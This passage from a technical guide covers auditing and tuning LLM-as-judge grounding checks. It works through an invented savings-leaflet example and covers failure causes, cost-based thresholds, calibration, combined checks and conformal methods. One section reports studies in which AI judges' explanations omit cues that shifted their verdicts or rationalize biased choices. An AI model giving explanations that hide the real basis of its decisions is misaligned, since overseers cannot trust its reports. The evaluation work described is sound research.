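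The list of causes should describe things a reviewer can see, such as "the claim adds a true fact that the source doesn't contain." An explanation such as "the judge relied on its own knowledge" is a hypothesis to test later. If two causes apply, the reviewer should choose between them by a fixed rule, so that the counts add up to the number of failures.

Experts may disagree about why a check fails. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) examined a judge that decides whether a database query matches the question it is meant to answer. They sorted 148 of the judge's false flags into seven causes, but agreement with a second coder was poor (a kappa of 0.29). Kappa rose to 0.47 with only two causes.

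The most common cause accounted for 98 of the 148 false flags. The judge's input included a preview of each query's results, which contained legitimate codes such as "E" and "z", and the judge flagged the query for including invalid grades. When the researchers removed the preview, 93 of the 98 disappeared.

Removing the preview seems to have made the judge more lenient in general, so the test is weaker evidence about the invalid grades than the 93 alone would be. The published rates imply that about 42 of the other 50 false flags disappeared too, and the share of faulty queries that the judge accepted rose from 14% to 60%.

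A confirming test therefore needs two controls. The first is to rerun the check on the unchanged claims, as in the paraphrase test. The second is to make the same change to claims where the suspected cause is absent, which shows whether the change has affected the check's overall strictness.

Small samples also make the counts uncertain. Suppose 40 false rejections remain after the label review, 18 caused by omissions and 12 by missed calculations. Omissions then account for 45% of the errors (95% interval 31% to 60%) and missed calculations for 30% (18% to 45%), so omissions may not be the more common cause. These shares also don't measure how often each cause leads to a false rejection in use.

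### An analysis of missed errors and false alarms

In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had four language models describe in free text every unsupported detail in a summary. In one of their examples, a summary says Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were both 39, but the article gives Armstrong's age as 38. A free-text description can specify that Armstrong's age is wrong, which would be unclear from highlighting "both 39 years old".

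Their benchmark has 1,405 summaries with 2,131 known errors. They started from an existing collection, had GPT-4o suggest errors that its annotators had missed, and checked the suggestions by hand. They found errors in 128 of 500 summaries labelled as sound.

GPT-4o also matched each model's descriptions to the known errors. Measured against human matching, its precision was 0.95 and its recall 0.92. Because GPT-4o was used both to find errors and to score the results, the evaluation may still favour the kinds of error that GPT-4o detects.

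Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.67 when prompted to reason first. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of its descriptions were correct. With neither reasoning nor examples, it found only 26% of the errors and its F1 was 0.40. Asking the models to list every error also gave better overall verdicts than asking them directly whether a summary was consistent, because they missed fewer faulty summaries.

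The researchers then read a random sample of 150 missed errors and 100 false alarms from each model. The table shows GPT-4o's missed errors, with examples for the savings leaflet.

| Missed error | Leaflet example | Count | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact absent from the source | The year the provider really started | 102 | 68% (60% to 75%) |
| False fact absent from the source | A wrong starting year | 17 | 11% (7% to 17%) |
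| Source facts altered or wrongly combined | "Guaranteed 2.5%" or "guaranteed 4.2%" | 31 | 21% (15% to 28%) |

True facts absent from the source were the most common kind of missed error for all four models. The false alarms fell into five categories:

- **Missed deduction:** the judge rejects something that follows from the source, such as the difference of 2.7 percentage points.
- **Omission:** it flags a claim about the guaranteed rate because the claim doesn't mention the surrender charge.
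- **Overlooked information:** it reports that the leaflet gives no surrender charge.
- **Overly literal reading:** it objects to "cashing in" because the leaflet has "surrender".
- **Invention:** it objects to a figure that is in neither the claim nor the leaflet.

Missed deductions and omissions were the most common. Peisakhovsky and colleagues published the study at ACL 2026, but all four models date from 2024, so the shares may differ for current judges.

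### Omissions flagged as errors

The prompts told the models to look only for unsupported facts in the summary and to ignore omissions, but the models flagged omissions anyway. Thorat, Laban and Wu (2024), in *SummExecEdit*, found a similar problem when they reviewed 350 faulty explanations from language models. Of these, 15.4% were about details missing from the summary instead of the actual error.

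Telling a grounding check to ignore all omissions would also be wrong. A claim about the surrender charge is unsupported if it leaves out "before year 5", but a claim about the guaranteed rate can leave out the charge and still be supported. A prompt could explain this difference with one example of each, though a developer would have to test whether the check then raises fewer false alarms and still catches dropped conditions.

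### Does the judge's own knowledge cause the missed errors?

Peisakhovsky and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o missed true additions because it already knew them to be true. They tested this in two ways.

The first was P(True), the probability that a model assigns to an answer being correct. For each missed addition, annotators wrote a question to which the added fact was the answer. They asked GPT-4o whether that answer was correct, ten times with the options in each order, and averaged the results. For the 102 true additions, most scores were close to 1, so GPT-4o's knowledge did include most of these facts.

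But P(True) doesn't show that this knowledge caused the misses. The researchers measured it only for errors that GPT-4o missed, and the true additions that GPT-4o caught might score just as high. The 68% share doesn't show it either. If about two thirds of all the errors in the benchmark were true additions, a judge that missed every kind of error equally often would produce the same share. The miss rate for each kind would show whether GPT-4o missed true additions more often than other errors.

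The second test is stronger because it changes the claim. Annotators replaced each true addition with a similar false one, such as swapping London for another British city, and GPT-4o then caught 88.1% of the errors. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4o found only about half of all the errors in the main test. A rerun on the unchanged summaries would probably have caught no more than half of these errors.

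However, the replacement may have changed more than the truth of the claim. Suppose an article about protests mentions the Metropolitan Police but never names London. "London" is then a fair inference, though a strict annotator might still label it unsupported, while "Leeds" conflicts with the article. By the more lenient standard, the judge could be right to accept "London" and flag "Leeds". A cleaner test would replace the real names in both the source and the claim with invented ones, so that the judge has no prior knowledge of them. If it then flagged the addition, its knowledge of the real names probably led it to accept the original claim.

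In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and told them to mark the candidate against the reference. The researchers then swapped the reference for a wrong answer. A judge that follows instructions should accept a candidate that matches the wrong reference.

On science questions with randomly chosen wrong references, GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. It most often failed by rejecting a candidate that matched the reference, so a judge's knowledge can cause false rejections as well as false acceptances. With plausible wrong references, its accuracy fell less, from 99.1% to 77.1%, so some of the larger drop may be a reaction to absurd references. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on each of the four datasets.

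Lee and colleagues also tried the reverse swap. They took questions that a judge had answered wrongly and replaced the reference with the judge's wrong answer. Accuracy was almost the same with the original and swapped references, which Lee and colleagues interpret as evidence that judges fail only when the reference conflicts with the judge's own knowledge. But on these questions the original reference conflicts with the judge's answer, so a strong preference for its own knowledge should have lowered accuracy with the original references. Perhaps it didn't because models are less certain of the answers they get wrong.

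Prompting helped only partly. A more direct instruction to follow the reference cut GPT-4o's loss on the random science swaps from 48.7 points to 34.1. Step-by-step reasoning increased that loss to 66.2 points but reduced the loss on plausible swaps from 22.0 points to 17.8.

GPT-5's results suggest that newer judges have much less of this problem, at least in question answering. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that stronger models such as GPT-5.2 may be even more prone to it, but its evidence is how GPT-5.2 handled conflicts in other tasks, not its verdicts as a judge.

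### Coding the leaflet claims

The next table applies the method to errors a check might make on the leaflet. Each test changes one thing in the claim or the leaflet and keeps the rest the same.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects "certain to earn at least 1.5%" | Reliance on shared wording | Put the claim's wording into the leaflet. Does the check now accept it? |
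| Rejects the difference of 2.7 points | Missed calculation | Add the difference to the leaflet. Does the check now accept it? |
| Accepts "guaranteed 4.2%" | Matches the number only | Change 4.2% to 2.5%. Does the check now reject it? |
| Accepts the 3% charge without "before year 5" | Missed condition | Give the condition its own sentence in the leaflet. Does the check now reject the claim? |
| Flags "guaranteed 1.5%" for not mentioning the charge | Omission treated as an error | Delete the charge from the leaflet. Does the flag disappear? |
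| Accepts the provider's true starting year | The judge's own knowledge | Replace the provider's name with an invented one. Does the check now reject it? |

The last test needs a leaflet from a real, well-known provider, since no model can know the history of an invented one.

One test may not show why a check fails. A check that rejects "guaranteed 2.5%" but accepts "guaranteed 4.2%" could be just matching numbers, or it could be distinguishing the rates correctly but ignoring how firm the promise is. The claim "The illustrated rate is 1.5%" helps to tell these apart, because it attaches a number from the leaflet to the wrong rate without adding a promise. If the check accepts this claim too, it is probably matching numbers. If it rejects the claim, it more likely fails to account for the word "guaranteed".

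### Can a judge's explanation be trusted?

Reading the judge's explanation is quicker than running these tests, but the explanation may misdescribe the text. Even if it describes the text correctly, it may not give the actual reason for the verdict.

The first problem was common in older models. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (2023) found only three models that correctly explained factual errors in more than half of the annotated cases. In tests by Thorat and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus detected 67% of the faulty summaries, but its joint score for detecting and explaining the error was only 0.49. Of the 350 faulty explanations they reviewed, 45.4% pointed to an unrelated part of the text. A judge can therefore reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, and an error analysis limited to wrong verdicts will miss these cases.

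Researchers study the second problem by adding a cue that shouldn't matter and checking whether the explanation mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had judges choose between two responses, one labelled as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950. Swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices between pieces of creative writing by 16% towards whichever was marked as new, but the explanations never mentioned the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) ran similar tests on more judges and found that six of them acknowledged the cues at an average rate of 0% on a set of factual questions.

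A judge's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries with labels naming the system that wrote each one. The labels were correct, false or missing. They found that the explanations shifted to fit the labels even though the summaries were the same, and they call this rationalization bias.

In these three studies, judges compared the quality of two texts. A grounding check has a narrower task, so irrelevant cues may affect it less. A developer can test this by labelling the same claim as written by an expert in one run and by a chatbot in another.

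A judge's explanations can still suggest causes. Liu, Wu and Fang found the invalid-grades problem by reading the judge's stated reasons, then tested it by removing the preview. But counting how often a judge gives a reason doesn't show how often that reason caused the failure. People are also poor at spotting bad reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of models' moral judgements, readers' trust in the reasoning depended more on whether they agreed with the verdict than on whether they noticed errors.

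Tapwal and colleagues propose having the judge first write notes with quotations from the source, then score from those notes alone, without changing them. This made both verdicts and explanations much less sensitive to the labels. The notes could still leave out whatever influenced the judge while it was writing them.

A developer can test a judge's stated reason for flagging a claim by changing the source text to address it and running the judge again. If the reason is "the leaflet gives no guarantee for bonuses", the developer can add such a guarantee to the leaflet. If the flag disappears, the stated reason probably mattered. If the judge flags the claim again for a new reason, the first one was either not the real cause or not the only one.

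## How should a check be tuned and combined with others for a given use?

After a developer has fixed the causes of failure they can find, a check will still produce some false positives and false negatives. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the best threshold depends on how serious each kind is.

### A threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that a claim is unsupported, and suppose that correct verdicts cost nothing. Accepting the claim then costs p × C_accept on average, where C_accept is the cost of a false acceptance. Flagging it costs (1 − p) × C_reject, where C_reject is the cost of a false rejection. Flagging is cheaper when:

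p > C_reject ÷ (C_reject + C_accept)

If a false acceptance is 20 times as harmful as a false rejection, the check should flag any claim with more than a 1/21 (about 5%) chance of being unsupported. It should therefore flag a claim that is 94% likely to be supported. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives this rule for classifiers generally and notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

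Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. Suppose a person reviews every flagged claim and always reaches the right answer, and each review costs v. Flagging then costs v whether or not the claim is supported, so the threshold becomes v ÷ C_accept. With a £50 review and a £100 false acceptance, that is 50%, while the simpler formula would give 33%.

Mistakes can also be more harmful for some claims than for others. A customer who wrongly believes that 4.2% is guaranteed may lose ten times as much on £10,000 as on £1,000, so the threshold should be lower for larger sums.

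Some checks return only a verdict, so they have no threshold to adjust, but a developer can still choose between them by weighing the harm each kind of error would do. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a cheap decision model, with GPT-6 Astra, whose provider doesn't release its probabilities, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The two models' balanced accuracy, averaged over the datasets, was almost the same, at 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for Astra. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims and Astra 14%, while the published figures imply that Jev rejected about 18% of the supported claims and Astra about 27%.

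At those rates, in 1,000 claims of which 5% are unsupported, Astra would accept about 4.5 fewer unsupported claims than Jev and flag about 80 more supported ones. Fees aside, Astra is the better choice only if a false acceptance is more than about 18 times as harmful as a false rejection. Astra's fees were 187 times as high as Jev's.

### Are the scores really probabilities?

The cost formula needs calibrated scores. Among claims that a check scores at 5%, about 5% should turn out to be unsupported. To test this, a developer can group labelled claims by score and compare each group's average score with its share of unsupported claims. The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

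ECE = Σ (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |share unsupported − average score|

A low ECE doesn't make a check useful. If 5% of claims are unsupported, a check that gives every claim a 5% chance of being unsupported has an ECE of zero but doesn't separate supported claims from unsupported ones. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a similar weakness and adds that ECE depends on the number of groups used to calculate it.

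An average calibration error can also hide errors near the threshold, where they matter most. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.05 for AlignScore and describes this as strong calibration. But an average gap of 5 percentage points is as large as a 5% threshold. It is better to label extra claims that score near the threshold. If 10 of 200 such claims are unsupported, the 95% confidence interval for the true unsupported share is 2.7% to 9.0%.

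Scores from a balanced training set are usually too high for a system in which few claims are unsupported. Elkan shows how to correct them when only the base rate has changed. In terms of odds, p ÷ (1 − p), the correction is:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the new base rate ÷ odds of the old one)

If the base rate of unsupported claims is 5% instead of 50%, the odds that a claim is unsupported are divided by 19, so a score of 50% becomes 5%. A check trained on balanced data and used at its default threshold of 0.5 is therefore already set for a use where a false acceptance is 19 times as bad as a false rejection. Lowering the threshold to 5% without correcting the scores for the base rate would make the check flag claims with only about a 0.3% probability of being unsupported.

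Other miscalibration needs labelled data to fix. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) recommends it for a verifier whose raw scores were overconfident, with an ECE of 0.111. Temperature scaling uses a single factor to make all the scores more or less extreme. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) fitted this factor to Jev's scores separately for three tasks, using small labelled sets. The resulting probabilities fitted new data better for one task and worse for the other two, so the correction needs testing on separate labels.

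### Tuning the threshold on labelled claims

A developer can also choose a threshold directly from labelled claims, without treating the scores as probabilities. Godbole and Jia did this in the RAGTruth experiment where they tested the correction formula. They again used one language model's claims to improve the estimates of how often the other five made unsupported claims. The table shows the average error of these estimates in percentage points.

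| Part of RAGTruth | Default threshold | Tuned to match the labelled rate | Tuned for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to web questions | 14.4 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Text from business data | 15.4 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning for balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four parts. Balanced accuracy ignores how common each class is, so when unsupported claims are rare, tuning for it tends to select thresholds that produce many false flags. The threshold that matched the labelled rate isn't necessarily right for a filter either, because it only makes missed errors and false flags equal in number, regardless of how serious each kind of error is.

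The tuned thresholds worked well on other models doing the same task, even when Godbole and Jia tuned them on GPT-3.5-turbo, whose errors were too rare for the correction formula to work. But each threshold was tuned and tested within one part of RAGTruth, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would work on a new dataset. Godbole and Jia advise checking verdicts by hand in every new domain and on every new system. The AttrScore threshold that didn't work across test sets supports that advice.

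### Letting either of two checks flag a claim

Suppose one check has a false acceptance rate of 20% and a false rejection rate of 10%, and another has rates of 30% and 5%. If either may flag a claim, an unsupported claim gets through only when both miss it, while a supported claim passes only when both accept it. If their errors are independent:

false acceptance rate = 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

false rejection rate = 1 − 0.90 × 0.95 = 14.5%

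With 1,000 claims, 5% of them unsupported, the pair accepts 7 fewer unsupported claims than the first check alone and flags about 43 more supported ones. That is worthwhile if a false acceptance does more than about six times as much harm as a false rejection. Requiring both checks to flag a claim instead raises the false acceptance rate to 44% and lowers the false rejection rate to 0.5%. The FACTWASH gate works this way, since its second model can only cancel flags.

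Independence usually fails because the same claims are hard for many checks, and because models learn from similar data. Do Rosario and Atef's counts imply that Jev and Astra were both wrong on 66 of the 495 claims, when independent errors would have coincided on about 22. The correlation between their errors was about 0.54, although wrong labels probably account for some of the shared errors. If φ is the correlation between two checks' errors on unsupported claims, the share that both miss is:

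a₁a₂ + φ√(a₁(1 − a₁)a₂(1 − a₂))

If the errors of the two checks in the example had a correlation of 0.5 on both supported and unsupported claims, the pair would accept 15% of unsupported claims instead of 6%, and reject 11% of supported claims instead of 14.5%.

Adding more judges helps little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave 1,000 entailment questions to nine models from seven families. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. By a standard formula, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so errors may be less correlated on clear claims. A developer can measure the correlation between two checks by running both on the same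 labelled claims and counting shared errors separately for each class.

A fair test should also compare the pair with the better single check at a stricter threshold. If that check alone matches the pair's false acceptance rate with no more false rejections, the second check adds work without reducing errors.

### Routing claims to different tests

Checks that work in different ways are less likely to share errors, which is a reason to send each part of a claim to the test that suits it:

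| Part of the claim | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A number | A program finds the right figure, recalculates if necessary and compares | "2.7 percentage points above the guaranteed rate" |
| A promise or forecast | A judge answers only how firmly the source states it | "The policy will earn 4.2%" |
| Anything else | A general judge reads the whole source | "The policy has a surrender charge" |

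The claim "The policy earns a guaranteed 4.2% a year" needs the first two tests and should pass only if both accept their part. Each specialised test's verdict should also replace the general judge's verdict on that part. Otherwise, the judge can still reject a correct calculation because the leaflet doesn't state the result, and the calculator reduces false acceptances but not the judge's false rejections.

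The step that sorts the claims also makes errors. Suppose the calculator accepts 5% of wrong numbers and the general judge accepts 25%. If the sorting step mistakenly sends one in ten numerical claims to the judge, the combined system accepts 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7% of wrong numbers. The claims most likely to be missorted are those without an obvious marker, such as "stable debt levels" or a rate that is "locked in".

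Li and colleagues' results indirectly support sending calculations elsewhere. Jev was about as accurate as GPT-6 Astra when the verdict could be read directly from the text, but 14 points worse on mathematics and 28 points worse on logic puzzles. Those tasks mostly involved choosing the better of two answers, so the gap may differ for grounding checks.

Another approach is to let a cheap check decide the claims it is confident about and pass the rest to a stronger check. Do Rosario and Atef's cascade from Jev to Astra had a balanced accuracy of 74.1% at about a third of Astra's cost. However, sending the same share of claims to Astra at random worked equally well, so Jev's confidence didn't help select which claims to pass on. The cascade also accepted 19% of unsupported claims, compared with 14% for Astra alone.

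Li and colleagues had more success with the same two models. Their cascade scored 90.2% on a mixture of preference and grounding tasks, versus 89.0% for random selection at the same cost. Confidence was less reliable when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. The two studies used different tasks and sample sizes, so a developer should include random selection as a control.

### Abstention and a fixed review budget

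A check can also abstain and leave the decision to a person, as VeriFin did when it couldn't link an answer to tagged facts. Abstaining makes sense when a review costs less than the expected cost of either automatic verdict. Suppose a false acceptance costs £100, a false rejection £5 and a review £2, and reviewers are always right. The check should accept claims that are less than 2% likely to be unsupported, reject those that are more than 60% likely to be, and send the rest to a person.

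When a check is allowed to abstain, higher precision can hide a drop in the share of errors it catches. *HALT-RAG* (Goswami and Kurra, 2025) let an ensemble of entailment classifiers abstain on the roughly 10% of HaluEval cases where it was least confident. Its precision on summaries rose from 71% to 80%, but the published F1 scores imply that the share of errors it caught among the remaining summaries fell from 85% to 77%. That is a change for the worse in a system where false acceptances do serious harm.

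If reviewers don't have time to read every flagged claim, the developer has to decide in advance what happens to the rest. The example check from earlier flags 135 of 1,000 claims, 40 of them correctly. If reviewers can read only 50 of the flagged claims, chosen at random, they will find about 15 of the 50 unsupported claims. If the unread claims are released, about 35 unsupported claims will get through, including the 10 the check didn't flag. The whole system would then have a false acceptance rate of about 70%, compared with 20% for the check alone. Withholding the unread claims would block about 60 supported ones.

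Reviewers can do better by starting with the claims with the highest expected cost, p × C_accept. If the loss is proportional to the sum, a claim about a £50,000 policy with a 10% chance of being unsupported should come before one about a £500 policy with a 60% chance. Part of the review budget should go to a random sample of accepted claims, because reviewers who read only flagged claims never see the unsupported claims that the check accepts.

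### Conformal thresholds

Conformal methods use labelled examples to choose a threshold that limits an error rate. To keep the false acceptance rate at or below a target α:

1. Collect n claims that people have labelled unsupported, and have the check score how likely each is to be unsupported.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Calculate k = α × (n + 1), rounded down.
4. Flag every new claim that scores at least as high as the kth lowest score.

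With 99 labelled claims and a target of 5%, k is 5. A new unsupported claim is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the sorted list, so it has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold. With fewer than 19 labelled claims, k is 0, and the only way to guarantee the 5% target is to flag every claim.

The same idea can limit false rejections if the labelled examples are all supported. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) does this while combining several scores. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) applies a related guarantee to a chain of judges, where each judge passes its low-confidence cases to the next. The guarantee limits how often the final verdicts differ from human judgments.

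The guarantee holds on average over many sets of labelled claims. With a single set of 99 claims, the actual false acceptance rate will usually be between 2% and 10%.

Setting a threshold to limit one type of error doesn't limit the other. In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) combined embedding similarity, entailment and word-level scores, and set a conformal threshold to catch 95% of hallucinations. On RAGTruth, the check caught 94.5% of them but also flagged 88% of the faithful answers. On HaluEval, it flagged every faithful answer. A conformal threshold can't make a weak score better at distinguishing hallucinations from faithful answers.

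The method also assumes that the labelled claims and the new ones are exchangeable, as if drawn at random from a single pool. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when this assumption fails. Their system removes low-scoring claims so that everything left in an answer is true with a chosen target probability. When they set the threshold on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's claims, the share of fully true answers could fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics.

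Replacing 10% to 50% of the true claims with plausible false ones sharply reduced the share of fully true answers. Including enough false claims in the calibration data brought that share back to the target, but the stricter threshold left many more answers with no claims. This measure counts empty answers as true, so a system can meet its target by returning empty answers.

Even rewording questions can break the assumption. When only the new questions are reworded, Xin and colleagues needed an extra condition on how paraphrases are generated to keep the guarantee. Wrong labels also weaken the guarantee. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) acknowledges this problem with its own labels, which came from a language model.

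A check can also meet a limit on the overall rate while failing completely on one kind of claim. If false guarantees make up 5% of the unsupported claims about savings policies, a check could accept all of them and still meet a 5% limit. Setting a separate threshold for each claim type prevents this, if there are enough labelled examples of each.

### A release test

Before releasing a system, a developer can test the check on claims that played no part in tuning and report both error rates by claim type. When Do Rosario and Atef chose their cascade's threshold on the same claims they used to score it, its balanced accuracy came out 1.7 points higher than when they kept the two apart. The developer should also fix the limits beforehand. Here is an invented result, with 95% intervals, where the rule is that the upper end of the false acceptance interval must be below 10%:

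| Claim type | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | 8 of 200 (2% to 8%) | 24 of 200 (8% to 17%) | Pass |
| Numbers | 6 of 200 (1% to 6%) | 10 of 200 (3% to 9%) | Pass |
| Certainty | 15 of 50 (19% to 44%) | 2 of 50 (1% to 13%) | Fail |
| All | 29 of 450 (5% to 9%) | 36 of 450 (6% to 11%) | Pass |

The check passes overall but accepts nearly a third of the claims that inflate certainty. A second limit, on false rejections, would stop a developer from passing the test by flagging almost everything.

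The developer should repeat the test whenever the check, the sources or the model that writes the answers changes. If only the check has changed, the developer can reuse the old labelled claims and compare the new verdicts with the previous version's to see which claims are affected. A new writing model or a new kind of source requires newly labelled claims, because rerunning the same check on the old ones would only repeat the old result. A conformal threshold also has to be set again. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) states that "distribution shift requires recalibration".

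Hosted models can also change without any action by the developer. Do Rosario and Atef specified Jev's exact version in every request because the default name can point to a newer model. Li and colleagues ran Jev twice on the same 350 pairs of answers, in separate rounds of data collection. Seven verdicts changed, although the number of correct verdicts changed by only one.
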